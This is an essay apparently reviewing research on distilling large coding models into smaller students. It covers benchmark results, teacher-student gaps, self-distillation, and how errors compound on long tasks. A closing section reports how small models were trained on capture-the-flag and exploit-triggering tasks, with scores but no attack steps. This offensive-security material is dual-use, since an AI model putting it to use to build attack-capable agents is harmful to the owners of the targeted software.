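The first students to learn from agents' sessions did poorly. In late 2024, *SWE-Gym* trained Qwen2.5-Coder models on 491 successful sessions from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student with 7 billion parameters scored 10.6%, the one with 14 billion scored 16.4% and the one with 32 billion scored 20.6%, according to *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). Without this training, the 32-billion-parameter model scores about 9%, according to *SWE-TRACE* (2026).

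Ludwig and colleagues at NVIDIA started from the same family of Qwen models and got 52.7%, 60.8% and 62.2% at the same three sizes. Their teacher was Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters, and they trained the students on 313,000 sessions, more than 600 times as many as SWE-Gym used. In 300,000 of these, the teacher couldn't run the project's code and had to work out the repair by reading it. It could run tests in the other 13,000. The largest student scored 55.7% instead of 62.2% when trained on those 13,000 alone. The threefold rise since SWE-Gym therefore came from a stronger teacher, far more data and changes in how the students trained and worked, rather than from a better small model to start from.

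Real faults with working tests are scarce, so other researchers made artificial ones. SWE-smith plants faults in working projects. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), Pham, Phan and colleagues blank out a piece of a program, have a model rewrite it, and keep the versions that fail a test. An agent trained on their faults solved 15.3% of SWE-bench Lite, a different selection of 300 tasks, compared with 13% for training on faults that people had collected, a difference of about seven tasks. This suggests that artificial faults can replace collected ones, but it is little evidence that they are better.

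More sessions from a good teacher don't always help. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 4,776 SWE-smith sessions from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it scored 25.3%, barely above its 24.4% without them. Training it on the same number of sessions from the same teacher, made with their SERA method, raised its score to 30.0%. But an older Qwen model of the same size had reached 32.6% with SWE-smith sessions, so how much a collection helps may depend heavily on the student.

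### How much of the gap the students recovered

The published scores are complete enough to estimate the share of the gap recovered by four students, each with 32 billion parameters. Two are Shen and colleagues' SERA models, each taught by a different model. The third comes from Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026), which used Qwen3-Coder as the teacher and kept only sessions whose repairs passed the tests. The fourth is Ludwig and colleagues' largest student.

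| Student and teacher | Training sessions | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SERA, from GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion) | part of 72,000 | 24.4% | 46.6% | 50.5% | 85% |
| SERA, from GLM-4.6 (357 billion) | part of 72,000 | 24.4% | 49.5% | 60.8% | 69% |
| CoderForge, from Qwen3-Coder (480 billion) | 155,000 | 36.4% | 59.4% | 69.6% | 69% |
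| SWE-HERO, from Qwen3-Coder (480 billion) | 313,000 | 9.0% | 62.2% | 69.6% | 88% |

The SERA figures are the most reliable because Shen and colleagues compared students and teachers under the same limit of 32,000 tokens per session. The other two rows combine results from different studies. Together AI did not report the teacher's score, so the 69.6% comes from Ludwig and colleagues. SWE-HERO's starting score of 9.0% comes from SWE-TRACE, which used a different agent program. This hardly affects the result, since any starting score between 0 and 20% gives SWE-HERO a share between 85% and 89%.

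A student that closes a larger share of the gap isn't necessarily better. CoderForge and SWE-HERO used the same teacher, and their students finished within three points of each other. But SWE-HERO's student started much lower, at 9%, so it had a wider gap to close and closed a larger share of it. Had CoderForge's student started at 9% too, the same final score would have given it a share of 83%.

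The two SERA rows show that a student may gain little from a stronger teacher. GLM-4.6 scored about 10 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air, but its student scored only 3 points higher than GLM-4.5-Air's student. With 8 billion parameters, both teachers' students scored 31.7%. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger teacher's advantage appeared only with large amounts of training data, so a developer with a small budget may do as well with the cheaper teacher.

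Students also fall further behind on tasks unlike those they trained on. Ludwig and colleagues trained only on Python sessions, then tested their largest student on 300 repairs in other programming languages. It solved 44.1%, while the teacher solved 54.7%, so the teacher's lead grew from 7 points to nearly 11. Much of what the student learned still carried over to the other languages, mostly because of the 300,000 training sessions in which no code was run. When trained without them, it solved only 30.8%.

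Conversely, students can match their teachers on a project they were trained on extensively. Shen and colleagues trained separate students on 8,000 sessions from each of three projects, for about $1,300 per project. With GLM-4.5-Air as the teacher, the results under the 32,000-token limit were as follows:

| Project | Student | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Django, for websites | 52.2% | 51.2% |
| SymPy, for algebra | 51.1% | 48.9% |
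| Sphinx, for documentation | 37.1% | 43.5% |

The first two differences are ties, because they are within the variation between repeated runs. A student trained on 16,000 sessions from many projects could not match the teacher on Django. The researchers explain this by saying that the specialised student has stored knowledge of the project in its parameters, while the teacher must read the code each time. They kept the test's fault reports out of the training data. But they took the code from five points across the years the test covers, so the later versions probably included fixes for some of the earlier faults.

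### Students that are already good

Most of these large gains were in models that started with little skill as agents. Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model with 9 billion parameters, solves 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified without extra training. SERA's best result is lower, at 54.2%, and came from a model over three times as large with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

Teaching such a model is harder. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher and about 5,000 repair tasks. It tested the students on SWE-bench Verified, the harder SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual set.

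| Qwen3.5-9B | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| After imitating the teacher's sessions | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| After on-policy distillation, comparing many tokens | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |
| After on-policy distillation, scoring one token | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |

Imitation made the student worse on all three. He and colleagues had kept the teacher's failed sessions in the training data, and they expect that using only successful ones would recover part of the lost performance. On-policy distillation also included failed attempts, in this case the student's own, and still helped.

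The teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 77.2% on Verified and 53.5% on Pro in its maker's tests. The student's best results closed about a fifth of the gap to those scores on each test. This is a rough estimate, because the maker used a different agent program and had corrected some of the Pro tasks, but it is still far below the 69–88% of the gap that the earlier students closed. Today's small models have often had extensive training of this kind before release, so another 5,000 tasks add less.

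Models can still have a lot to learn about new types of work. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), which tests software work that involves looking at a program's screen, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 11.1% to 33.3%.

### Why two scores for one model can disagree

The same model can score very differently depending on how testers run it. Shen and colleagues tested Devstral Small 2, a 24-billion-parameter model, on SWE-bench Verified. It solved 50.0% of the problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 59.1% with a limit of 64,000. Its developer reports 68.0% with 256,000. The 18-point difference between the lowest and highest scores is larger than most of the gaps between students and their teachers.

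A model's score also depends on the agent program it is used with. *Small coding models on Terminal-Bench 2* (2026) reports that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters of which 3 billion are active, scored 51.5% on a test of command-line work. *Qwen3.6-35B Beats Gemini 2.5 Pro*, an article about the test's public leaderboard, reports 24.6%. The most likely reasons for the gap are a different agent program and different time limits. A model may also have learned to work with only one set of tools. Raschka describes how the company Cohere added a few sessions from other agent programs to a small model's training, which improved its result with one of those programs by 10% without lowering its result with its usual one.

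A student can beat its teacher's single-attempt score if it gets several attempts. Together AI's student solved 59.4% of the tasks on the first attempt and 78.6% at least once in 16 attempts, while its teacher solved 69.6% in one attempt. The teacher would also improve with more attempts, and the student's owner still has to recognise which attempt succeeded. Ludwig and colleagues had other models choose among their students' repairs, and with 16 attempts to choose from, the result was about 15 points below what a perfect judge would have achieved.

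SWE-bench Verified has also become a doubtful measure. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026, saying that models had seen some of its problems in training and that many of the tests OpenAI checked rejected correct repairs. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) examines whether models have learned to solve the tasks or memorised them. Agents may also have copied repairs from a project's version history. Ludwig and colleagues ruled this out for their own students, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for many of the rival scores they list.

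### The newest small models

Developers have therefore moved to harder tests. Qwen's results from August 2026 show how its small, 27-billion-parameter models did on these tests alongside Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| LiveCodeBench v6: contest problems | 83.9% | 90.3% | 88.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro: difficult repairs | 53.5% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
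| Terminal-Bench 2.1: command-line work | 63.4% | 73.0% | 78.2% |
| NL2Repo-Bench: building a whole project | 36.2% | 42.3% | 47.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1: long software tasks | 13.3% | 42.2% | not given |

The small model beat Opus on SWE-bench Pro, but the scores are not fairly comparable because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own models and used Anthropic's published score for Opus. Opus led by about 5 points on command-line work and on building whole projects.

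Opus 4.6 was also no longer the best model by then. In its report on the coding model Laguna S 2.1, The Decoder names GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 as the leaders, and newer models have since overtaken them. Laguna came eleventh out of 22 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with 70.2%, so Qwen3.8-27B's 73.0% would put it around the middle of that list.

DeepSWE, a test from the company Datacurve that shares its name with the training project, separates models more clearly. Some open-weight models with more than a trillion parameters score below 10%, according to The Decoder. Qwen3.8-27B scores 42.2%, slightly above the 40.4% of Laguna, which has 118 billion parameters. A contest score can be a poor guide to this kind of work. Qwen3.7-Plus scored 89.6% on LiveCodeBench, almost as high as Qwen3.8-27B, but only 14.2% on DeepSWE.

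Qwen3.8-27B also scores close to much larger models on an outside measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which covers general ability as well as programming. It equalled OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and came within a point of GLM-5.2 and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion parameters (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*).

None of this shows how much of a small model's ability comes from a larger one. Qwen's description of Qwen3.8-27B doesn't mention a teacher. The company used large teachers for its earlier Qwen3 models, according to Hugging Face, but it may since have switched to teachers the same size as the student. Without a score from before the training, nobody can calculate how much of the gap that training closed. Muse Glimmer, which had a large, documented teacher, scored 51.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 51.7% on Terminal-Bench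 2.1 in Qwen's comparison, lower than either Qwen model.

### Older models, teachers and today's best

Students most clearly match large models from an earlier generation, even at repairing real software. In 2026, Ludwig and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student solved 52.7% of SWE-bench Verified. In January 2025, DeepSeek reported 49.2% for the 671-billion-parameter R1 and 50.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 32-billion-parameter student solved 62.2%, more than the 58.4% that SWE-TRACE lists for OpenAI's o3. The models ran in different agent programs, and better programs account for part of the improvement, but users of the small model benefit from them too.

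| Task | An older large model | The student's own teacher | The best models of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short functions | Matched by 2023 | Matched by 2023 | The test is too easy to tell |
| Contest problems | Matched by 2025 | R1's students fell short | Close, on a test that is nearly too easy |
| Repairs to real projects | Matched by 2026 | Usually 4 to 11 points behind, but level on some familiar projects | No fair comparison |
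| Long command-line and project work | Matched by 2026 | Too few results to tell | Behind |

The evidence on long command-line work comes from the public Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 24.6% and Qwen3-Coder, the teacher in two of the repair experiments, scored 23.9%. A gap of less than a point counts as a tie, and the smaller model was not Qwen3-Coder's student in those experiments. But at the same precision, the smaller model needs only a fourteenth of the memory, so it can run on a single workstation, while Qwen3-Coder needs a rack of data-centre processors.

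## What does the student fail to learn?

A student learns its teacher's way of writing and reasoning more easily than the teacher's knowledge. Training can make the student worse if the teacher's text is scarce or too unlike the student's own. Some of the apparently transferred skill is ability the student already had, because small models can improve a lot by training on their own answers. A student that is almost as reliable as its teacher on each step can fall far behind on a task with dozens of steps.

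### Style without skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, the best-known criticism of copying, came out before reasoning traces were common. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters to imitate ChatGPT. The training data were mostly conversations that users had posted online, about 16% of them on coding. The largest training set had 150 million tokens.

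About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's and rated roughly 70% of them as equal or better. The workers judged no code, because the researchers thought crowd workers could not review it reliably. On tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming (HumanEval), the imitation models did no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse, however much data they had seen.

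The models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style. Before training, the open model wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of its answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating its general conversations. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, similar to those in one of the tests. On that test, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20% before any imitation training, 15% after imitating general conversations and 27% after imitating the factual answers. ChatGPT scored 31%, so the narrow training closed 64% of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it closed 36%. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that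 fine-tuning mostly draws out what a model learned in its basic training, so a better starting model helps more than extra imitation.

### What reasoning traces changed

Later students did better. Developers started from stronger models and trained them on long worked solutions to one kind of problem instead of general conversations. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) used only supervised fine-tuning on such solutions and reached 61.8% on LiveCodeBench, more than rival models trained with reinforcement learning. This doesn't really contradict the 2023 study, in which narrow imitation had also worked.

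The form of a trace seems to matter a great deal. *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025) used checked solutions to 12,000 maths and 5,000 coding problems, but its subtitle attributes the benefit to "structure, not content". Ahmad and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they kept only the programs that passed their tests, so they gave priority to a wide range of problems. A student that imitates the form of a chat answer copies mostly tone and layout, but the form of a trace includes trying something, testing it and going back if it fails, so imitating it can make the student better at solving problems.

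However, a style of reasoning can't make up for missing knowledge. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) compares two distilled students over 256 attempts per question. One, from DeepSeek, had gained new knowledge from its training data and improved even on questions that the original model almost never solved. The other had learned only a style of reasoning. It became more reliable on questions that the original model already solved fairly often, but it gained little on the hardest ones and did worse on some of them.

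### When a better teacher makes a worse student

Even with plenty of good material, a small student may be unable to use everything a strong teacher offers. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured it by training teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. The students learned from the teachers' probabilities. The resulting law predicts a student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text, so lower is better:

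L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| L_S | The student's loss after distillation |
| L_T | The teacher's loss |
| N_S | The student's number of parameters |
| D_S | The number of tokens on which the student learns from the teacher |
| L̃_S | The loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens |
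| A, B, α, β, γ, c₀, c₁, d₁, f₁ | Positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results |

The student's loss is the teacher's loss plus a penalty for copying the teacher imperfectly. The last factor of the penalty shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more data. The other two factors grow as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's probabilities are harder to reproduce. The factor in square brackets changes how fast the penalty grows, depending on whether the teacher or the student is the better learner.

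If the teacher is much the better learner, that factor is close to 1. Writing K for the last factor, the law becomes

L_S ≈ L_T + K / L_T^c₀

As the teacher improves, the first term falls and the second rises. The student's loss is lowest when the teacher's loss is (c₀K)^(1/(1 + c₀)), and a teacher with a lower loss than that makes the student worse. The next table uses invented values, with c₀ = 2 for both students, K = 8 for the small one and K = 4 for the larger one.

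| Teacher's loss | Small student's loss | Larger student's loss |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 3.0 (weakest teacher) | 3.89 | 3.44 |
| 2.5 | 3.78 | 3.14 |
| 2.0 (strongest teacher) | 4.00 | 3.00 |

The small student does best with the middle teacher, and the larger student does best with the strongest. More training data also lowers K, which is consistent with the SERA finding that a stronger teacher helps only when there is plenty of data. In this law, the teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's loss.

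Busbridge and colleagues also found that distillation could not beat ordinary training once the student had enough data or computation. Before that point, distillation is more efficient only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses. But their law describes basic training on English web text, and it may not hold for a finished model that learns to program from worked solutions.

The evidence on finished models is mixed. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated an earlier maths experiment and added the students' scores from before the training, which the original had left out. Most of the students scored worse after the training, so the experiment had compared how far their scores fell. The paper then examined 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead. With teachers of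 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, distillation worked consistently on 11 tasks, and 8 of these showed signs of a capacity gap. But where the two teachers' own scores differed widely, the stronger teacher produced students that were as good or better. Its main advantage was that it solved more problems and so supplied more examples.

A strong teacher may also reason too differently from the student. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, and no simple rule based on size or model family predicted the best teacher. *The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) reports that small models learned less maths from solutions polished by a stronger model than from their own solutions, filtered for quality, even though rating software gave the polished ones higher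 marks.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) has the clearest example in code. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, was tested on 172 hard programming problems, with partial credit on a scale of 0 to 100. In each run, a different teacher scored the student's own attempts.

| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Student's score after training |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | not applicable | 7.10 |
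| A copy of the student, improved by reinforcement learning | 14.65 | 13.55 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.42 | 3.71 and 3.65 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next (125 billion parameters) | 34.99 | 3.07 and 3.40 |

When taught by an improved copy of itself, the student closed 85% of the gap between their scores. Training with either of the two stronger teachers roughly halved the student's score and shortened its typical reasoning on the test from about 57,000 tokens to fewer than 4,000. Of the three teachers, the improved copy gave the highest average probability to the tokens in the student's original reasoning. A similar experiment in maths, with the prediction registered in advance, gave the same ranking.

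Strong teachers don't always cause this damage. In the SWE-OPD experiment, the same 9-billion-parameter student improved at software repair when the larger Qwen3.6-27B scored its attempts. Ma's problems required tens of thousands of tokens of unbroken reasoning, which may give teacher and student more chance to diverge. Both of Ma's successful teachers, in code and in maths, were also derived from their students, so it is unclear whether an unrelated teacher would do as well if its reasoning were equally familiar to the student.

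Ma also trained the student directly on worked solutions. One pass through traces from Kimi K3 cut its score to 0.33. NVIDIA's much larger Nemotron 3.5 Super had benefited from the same teacher's traces, but small students in security training also failed to learn from terse traces by the strongest teachers. Three passes through Flash's solutions left the student's average almost unchanged at 6.88 but raised the average of its best of five attempts from 15.12 to 20.20, so it could now do better on some problems, though not reliably.

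### Too little data can do harm

Training a model on a small set of good worked solutions can be worse than not training it on any. *The Valley of Code Reasoning* (He, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) trained two small models that did not normally write out long reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B. The training sets held 1,000, 10,000 and 30,000 solutions to contest problems, mostly several per problem, from two strong reasoning models. Each smaller set was a random subset of the next larger one.

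| Training examples | Qwen's LiveCodeBench score | Qwen answers finished | Llama answers finished |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.6% | not given | not given |
| 1,000 | less than half the starting score | 18% | 46% |
| 10,000 | about 18% | 35% | 35% |
| 30,000 | 26.4% | 58% | 71% |

An answer counted as finished if it ended within 32,000 tokens. With 1,000 examples, Qwen seems to have learned to start reasoning at length but not to end it, and unfinished answers often repeated the same phrases. This explains Llama's results less well, because its score also fell by more than half at 1,000 examples even though it finished more answers than it did at 10,000.

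After the low point, the scores rose at least log-linearly, where log-linear growth means that each tenfold increase in data adds about the same number of points. Qwen gained at least 12 points from 1,000 to 10,000 examples and about 8 from 10,000 to 30,000. Tripling the data is a little less than half of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale, so the second rise was steeper. With only three training set sizes, however, the shape of the curve is uncertain.

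The researchers then further trained the Qwen student that had seen 30,000 examples. Another 6,000 correct solutions raised its score from 26.4% to 34.7%, and 6,000 incorrect ones raised it to 35.0%. The difficulty of the problems mattered more than whether the solutions were correct. An extra 4,000 solutions to easy and medium problems brought the score to 35.2%, compared with 29.6% for the same number of solutions to hard problems. Filtering a teacher's answers tilts the training data towards easy tasks, and these results suggest that this may do little harm at first, though a student that sees only easy tasks will eventually stop learning from them.

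Much larger collections of solutions still help. *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025) used about 2.5 million solutions in Python and C++, and its smaller students gained the most from the extra data. The 32-billion-parameter student seemed to be nearing the limit of what more solutions to the same kinds of problems could add.

### How much of the gain is the teacher's?

A student that improves after training on a teacher's solutions has not necessarily learned the teacher's skill. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a model without a teacher. They had it write one solution to each of about 10,000 contest problems, then trained it on those solutions. They ran no tests on the solutions and removed only empty answers and single-line stubs.

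Qwen3-30B-Instruct rose from 42.4% to 55.3% on LiveCodeBench v6. All six models in the study improved:

| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.7% | 16.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 34.0% | 41.5% | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 42.4% | 55.3% | 12.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 54.5% | 57.8% | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 66.1% | 68.2% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.1% | 74.4% | 5.3 |

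Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by dividing the positions in a program into forks and locks. At a fork, several continuations would work, such as a `for` or a `while` loop. At a lock, only one works, but the model still gives a little probability to many wrong tokens. If a program has 500 locks and the model has a 0.1% chance of picking a wrong token at each, it gets them all right only 61% of the time. Reducing that chance to 0.01% raises the success rate to 95%.

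When the models wrote their training solutions, the researchers increased the randomness but usually blocked the least likely tokens. The blocked tokens never appeared in the training text, so the model learned to avoid them, while the extra randomness preserved alternatives where several tokens could reasonably come next. Choosing tokens more cautiously without any training could not achieve both, and the best such setting raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score only to 43.5%. The model also improved, to 48.1%, after training on text so random that about 62% of the answers contained no usable code, so it can't have learned much about correct programming from that text.

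This result provides a control for experiments with a teacher. Suppose training on a larger model's solutions had raised Qwen3-30B-Instruct from 42.4% to 60%. In the usual comparison, the teacher would get credit for all 17.6 points. But training the model on its own solutions raises its score by 12.9 points, so the teacher's text would have added only 4.7. A fair test would train a second copy of the student on its own answers to the same problems. Few published results on distilled code models include this control, so their figures for the share of the gap recovered measure the student's improvement but not how much of it came from the teacher.

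The control doesn't rule out a contribution from the teacher. The three models that already reasoned at length gained only 2 to 5 points, and a student that has never reasoned this way has more to learn from a teacher. The control also excluded only new teachers. Qwen3 models had large teachers before their release, so self-distillation may have brought out skill that originally came from a larger model.

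Training on unchecked answers does not work everywhere, either. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) raised Qwen3-4B's score on the same test by up to 6.7 points, but the model had to check its own answers first. The evidence that this filtering was necessary was clearest for code. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), self-distillation helped only when every program in the training data had passed a strict launch test; a build check was not enough.

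One small experiment found that training a model on its own successful work did not make it better at repairing real projects. Pham and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder-32B repair artificial faults, then trained models of three sizes on 1,027 of its successful sessions. The 32-billion-parameter model, which was training on its own sessions, went from a score of 17.3% to 17.0% on SWE-bench Lite. If that result holds more widely, teachers contribute more to the much larger gains of students such as SWE-HERO than to the gains on contest problems.

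### Small errors on long tasks

Repairs and intrusions take many steps, so small differences in reliability compound. If every step must succeed, a model with a 99% success rate per step would complete the 32 steps of AISI's simulated corporate network 72% of the time (0.99³²), compared with 38% for a model with a 97% rate (0.97³²).

| Steps | 99% success per step | 97% success per step |
|---:|---:|---:|
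| 1 | 99% | 97% |
| 10 | 90% | 74% |
| 32 | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 37% | 5% |

A student only 2 percentage points behind its teacher on single steps would therefore complete the whole network about half as often, but a test of short exercises would hardly show the difference.

The calculation assumes that success or failure at one step doesn't affect the next, and that a single error ends the attempt. Real agents can often recover by reading an error message and trying something else. If the weaker model repairs half of its errors, only 1.5% of its steps fail for good, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises from 38% to 62%. If it can retry each failed step once, with the same 97% chance of success as the first try, it completes all 32 steps 97% of the time. Second tries are rarely independent of the first, though, and an early mistake that the model doesn't notice, such as editing the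 wrong file, can ruin many later steps.

The newest small models' scores don't collapse as the simple calculation might suggest. If every task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 took 32 independent steps, Qwen3.8-27B's score of 73.0% would imply a 99.0% success rate per step, and Claude Opus 4.6's 78.2% would imply 99.2%. Either the small model is almost as reliable at each step or it recovers from more of its errors, but we can't tell which from the final scores.

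Older small models often failed to finish a session. Before training, Pham and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student submitted no repair in 69% of its sessions on SWE-bench Lite. Training on the larger model's sessions reduced this to 33%, but did much less to teach the student to find the right repair. The share of faults it solved rose only from 4.7% to 8.0%.

A teacher's sessions rarely show how to recover from the kinds of mistakes the student makes, which may be one reason imitation made the SWE-OPD student worse at repairs.

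## Can a small model be trained to attack software?

Small models can be trained to do several of the tasks that make up an attack. Training a model to repair software does not by itself teach it these tasks, and sometimes hinders it. But small models trained on security work have become much better at solving hacking puzzles, triggering known flaws and taking full control of a computer on which they already had an ordinary account. So far, they have not been able to build a complete exploit for a well-protected program.

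### Does skill at repairing software carry over?

A model that repairs programs has to read unfamiliar code, run commands and test its own work, and so does an attacker. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether those skills are enough to attack software. It uses 1,507 flaws that Google's automated testing found in 188 open-source projects and that developers have since repaired. The agent gets a short description of the flaw and the code from before the repair, and has to write a proof of concept that triggers the flaw. A verifier then runs the proof of concept on both versions of the program. An attempt succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, so a crash with some other cause doesn't count.

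Three of the models in the first tests, including the SWE-Gym student, had 32 billion parameters and special training in software repair. None solved more than 2.0% of the CyberGym tasks. The tasks were hard for every model in 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 did best on the full set with 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 when given time to reason. But the study did not test the three students as they were before repair training, so we can't tell from the low scores whether that training helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

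Results on capture-the-flag tasks, or CTFs, suggest that training a model to repair software can make it worse at attacking software. In these security puzzles, the solver must recover a hidden string, the flag, from a deliberately flawed program or system. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested SWE-agent-LM-32B, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder with extra training in software repair, on 323 CTFs. The model solved 41 of them (12.7%). The model it started from solved 75 (23.2%), according to *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

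The repair-trained model with 7 billion parameters solved none at all, compared with 10.8% for its starting model. When the researchers read its sessions, they found that it was failing to follow basic instructions, which they put down to overfitting on repair work. A model can score zero for that reason even if it knows something about security. Zhuo and colleagues then gave all four models the same 9,464 security sessions to learn from, and most of the difference disappeared:

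| Model | Before security training | After security training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| With repair training, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion parameters | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| With repair training, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

(The Cyber-Zero tables list the first and third models as Qwen2.5-Instruct, but CTF-Dojo reports identical scores under the name Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct.) Repair training had apparently not destroyed what the models needed for the puzzles, but it had not given them an advantage either.

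Coding-oriented training shows no consistent effect in newer models. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that different developers had made from the same 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. The original solved 19.68% of a collection of university-level puzzles. After one developer's coding-oriented training, the model solved 4.79%, or nearly thirty fewer puzzles. After the other's, it solved 23.40%, or about seven more.

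### Learning from puzzles

Most of the early work on directly teaching attack skills used capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, because the flag makes success easy to check. For Cyber-Zero, a team at Amazon had DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, write thousands of imaginary puzzle-solving sessions based on solutions published by human players, without running any real puzzles. The team then trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on these sessions and tested them on puzzles from high-school, university and professional competitions.

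For the largest student, the published percentages correspond to the following numbers of solved puzzles. The teacher's results come from the CTF-Dojo study, which used the same agent program.

| Collection | Puzzles | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InterCode-CTF (high school) | 91 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| NYU CTF Bench (university) | 192 | 9 | 26 | 12 |
| Cybench (professional) | 40 | 2 | 7 | 11 |
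| All | 323 | 71 (22.0%) | 108 (33.4%) | 98 (30.3%) |

Overall, the 32-billion-parameter student matched its teacher, DeepSeek-V3, or did slightly better. This is less surprising given that DeepSeek-V3 had human solutions to draw on when it wrote the sessions, but not during the test. The researchers also kept only sessions that ended with the correct flag. The student therefore learned from better examples than the teacher's unaided work, and some of its skill came from the people who had written the solutions.

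The student still trailed the teacher on the 40 professional puzzles, solving 7 (17.5%) to the teacher's 11 (27.5%). The teacher's lead had shrunk from 9 puzzles at the start to 4, closing 56% of the gap. With so few puzzles, one lucky success raises a score by 2.5 points. The 14-billion-parameter student solved 8, one more than the larger student.

Training improved the 8-billion-parameter student's score about as much as a fourfold increase in size would. Its score over all the puzzles rose from 13.3% to 23.2%, slightly above the 22.0% that the 32-billion-parameter model scored without training.

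Training on a much smaller set of sessions worked nearly as well. CTF-Dojo is a collection of 658 puzzles that run on real software, so the teacher models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Coder, received the results of their commands. Zhuo and colleagues trained the same three Qwen3 models on 486 successful sessions, about a twentieth of the number in Cyber-Zero.

| Qwen3 student | No training | 486 CTF-Dojo sessions | 9,464 Cyber-Zero sessions |
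|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 billion parameters | 13.3% | 18.9% | 23.2% |
| 14 billion | 20.1% | 25.7% | 29.1% |
| 32 billion | 22.0% | 31.9% | 33.4% |

The large collection gave the largest student only 1.5 extra points but gave the smallest 4.3. Smaller models may need more examples of the same thing. But the CTF-Dojo sessions were also more realistic, and a real session may teach more than an imaginary one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of examples.

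Small training sets usually helped too, though they had done harm with contest problems. The 14-billion-parameter model was an exception, scoring 19.8% after training on 100 CTF-Dojo sessions, slightly lower than before training. After training on sessions for only a tenth of the Cyber-Zero puzzles, it solved 58.2% of the high-school collection, down from 60.4%.

*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes a still smaller student, a 4-billion-parameter model from the security company Alias Robotics that learned by on-policy distillation from a larger open model. It was tested on a version of Cybench that splits the 40 puzzles into 171 smaller questions and allows five steps for each. Its score rose from 7.6% to 21.1%, or from 13 questions to 36, after about 314 hours of processor time on workstation hardware.

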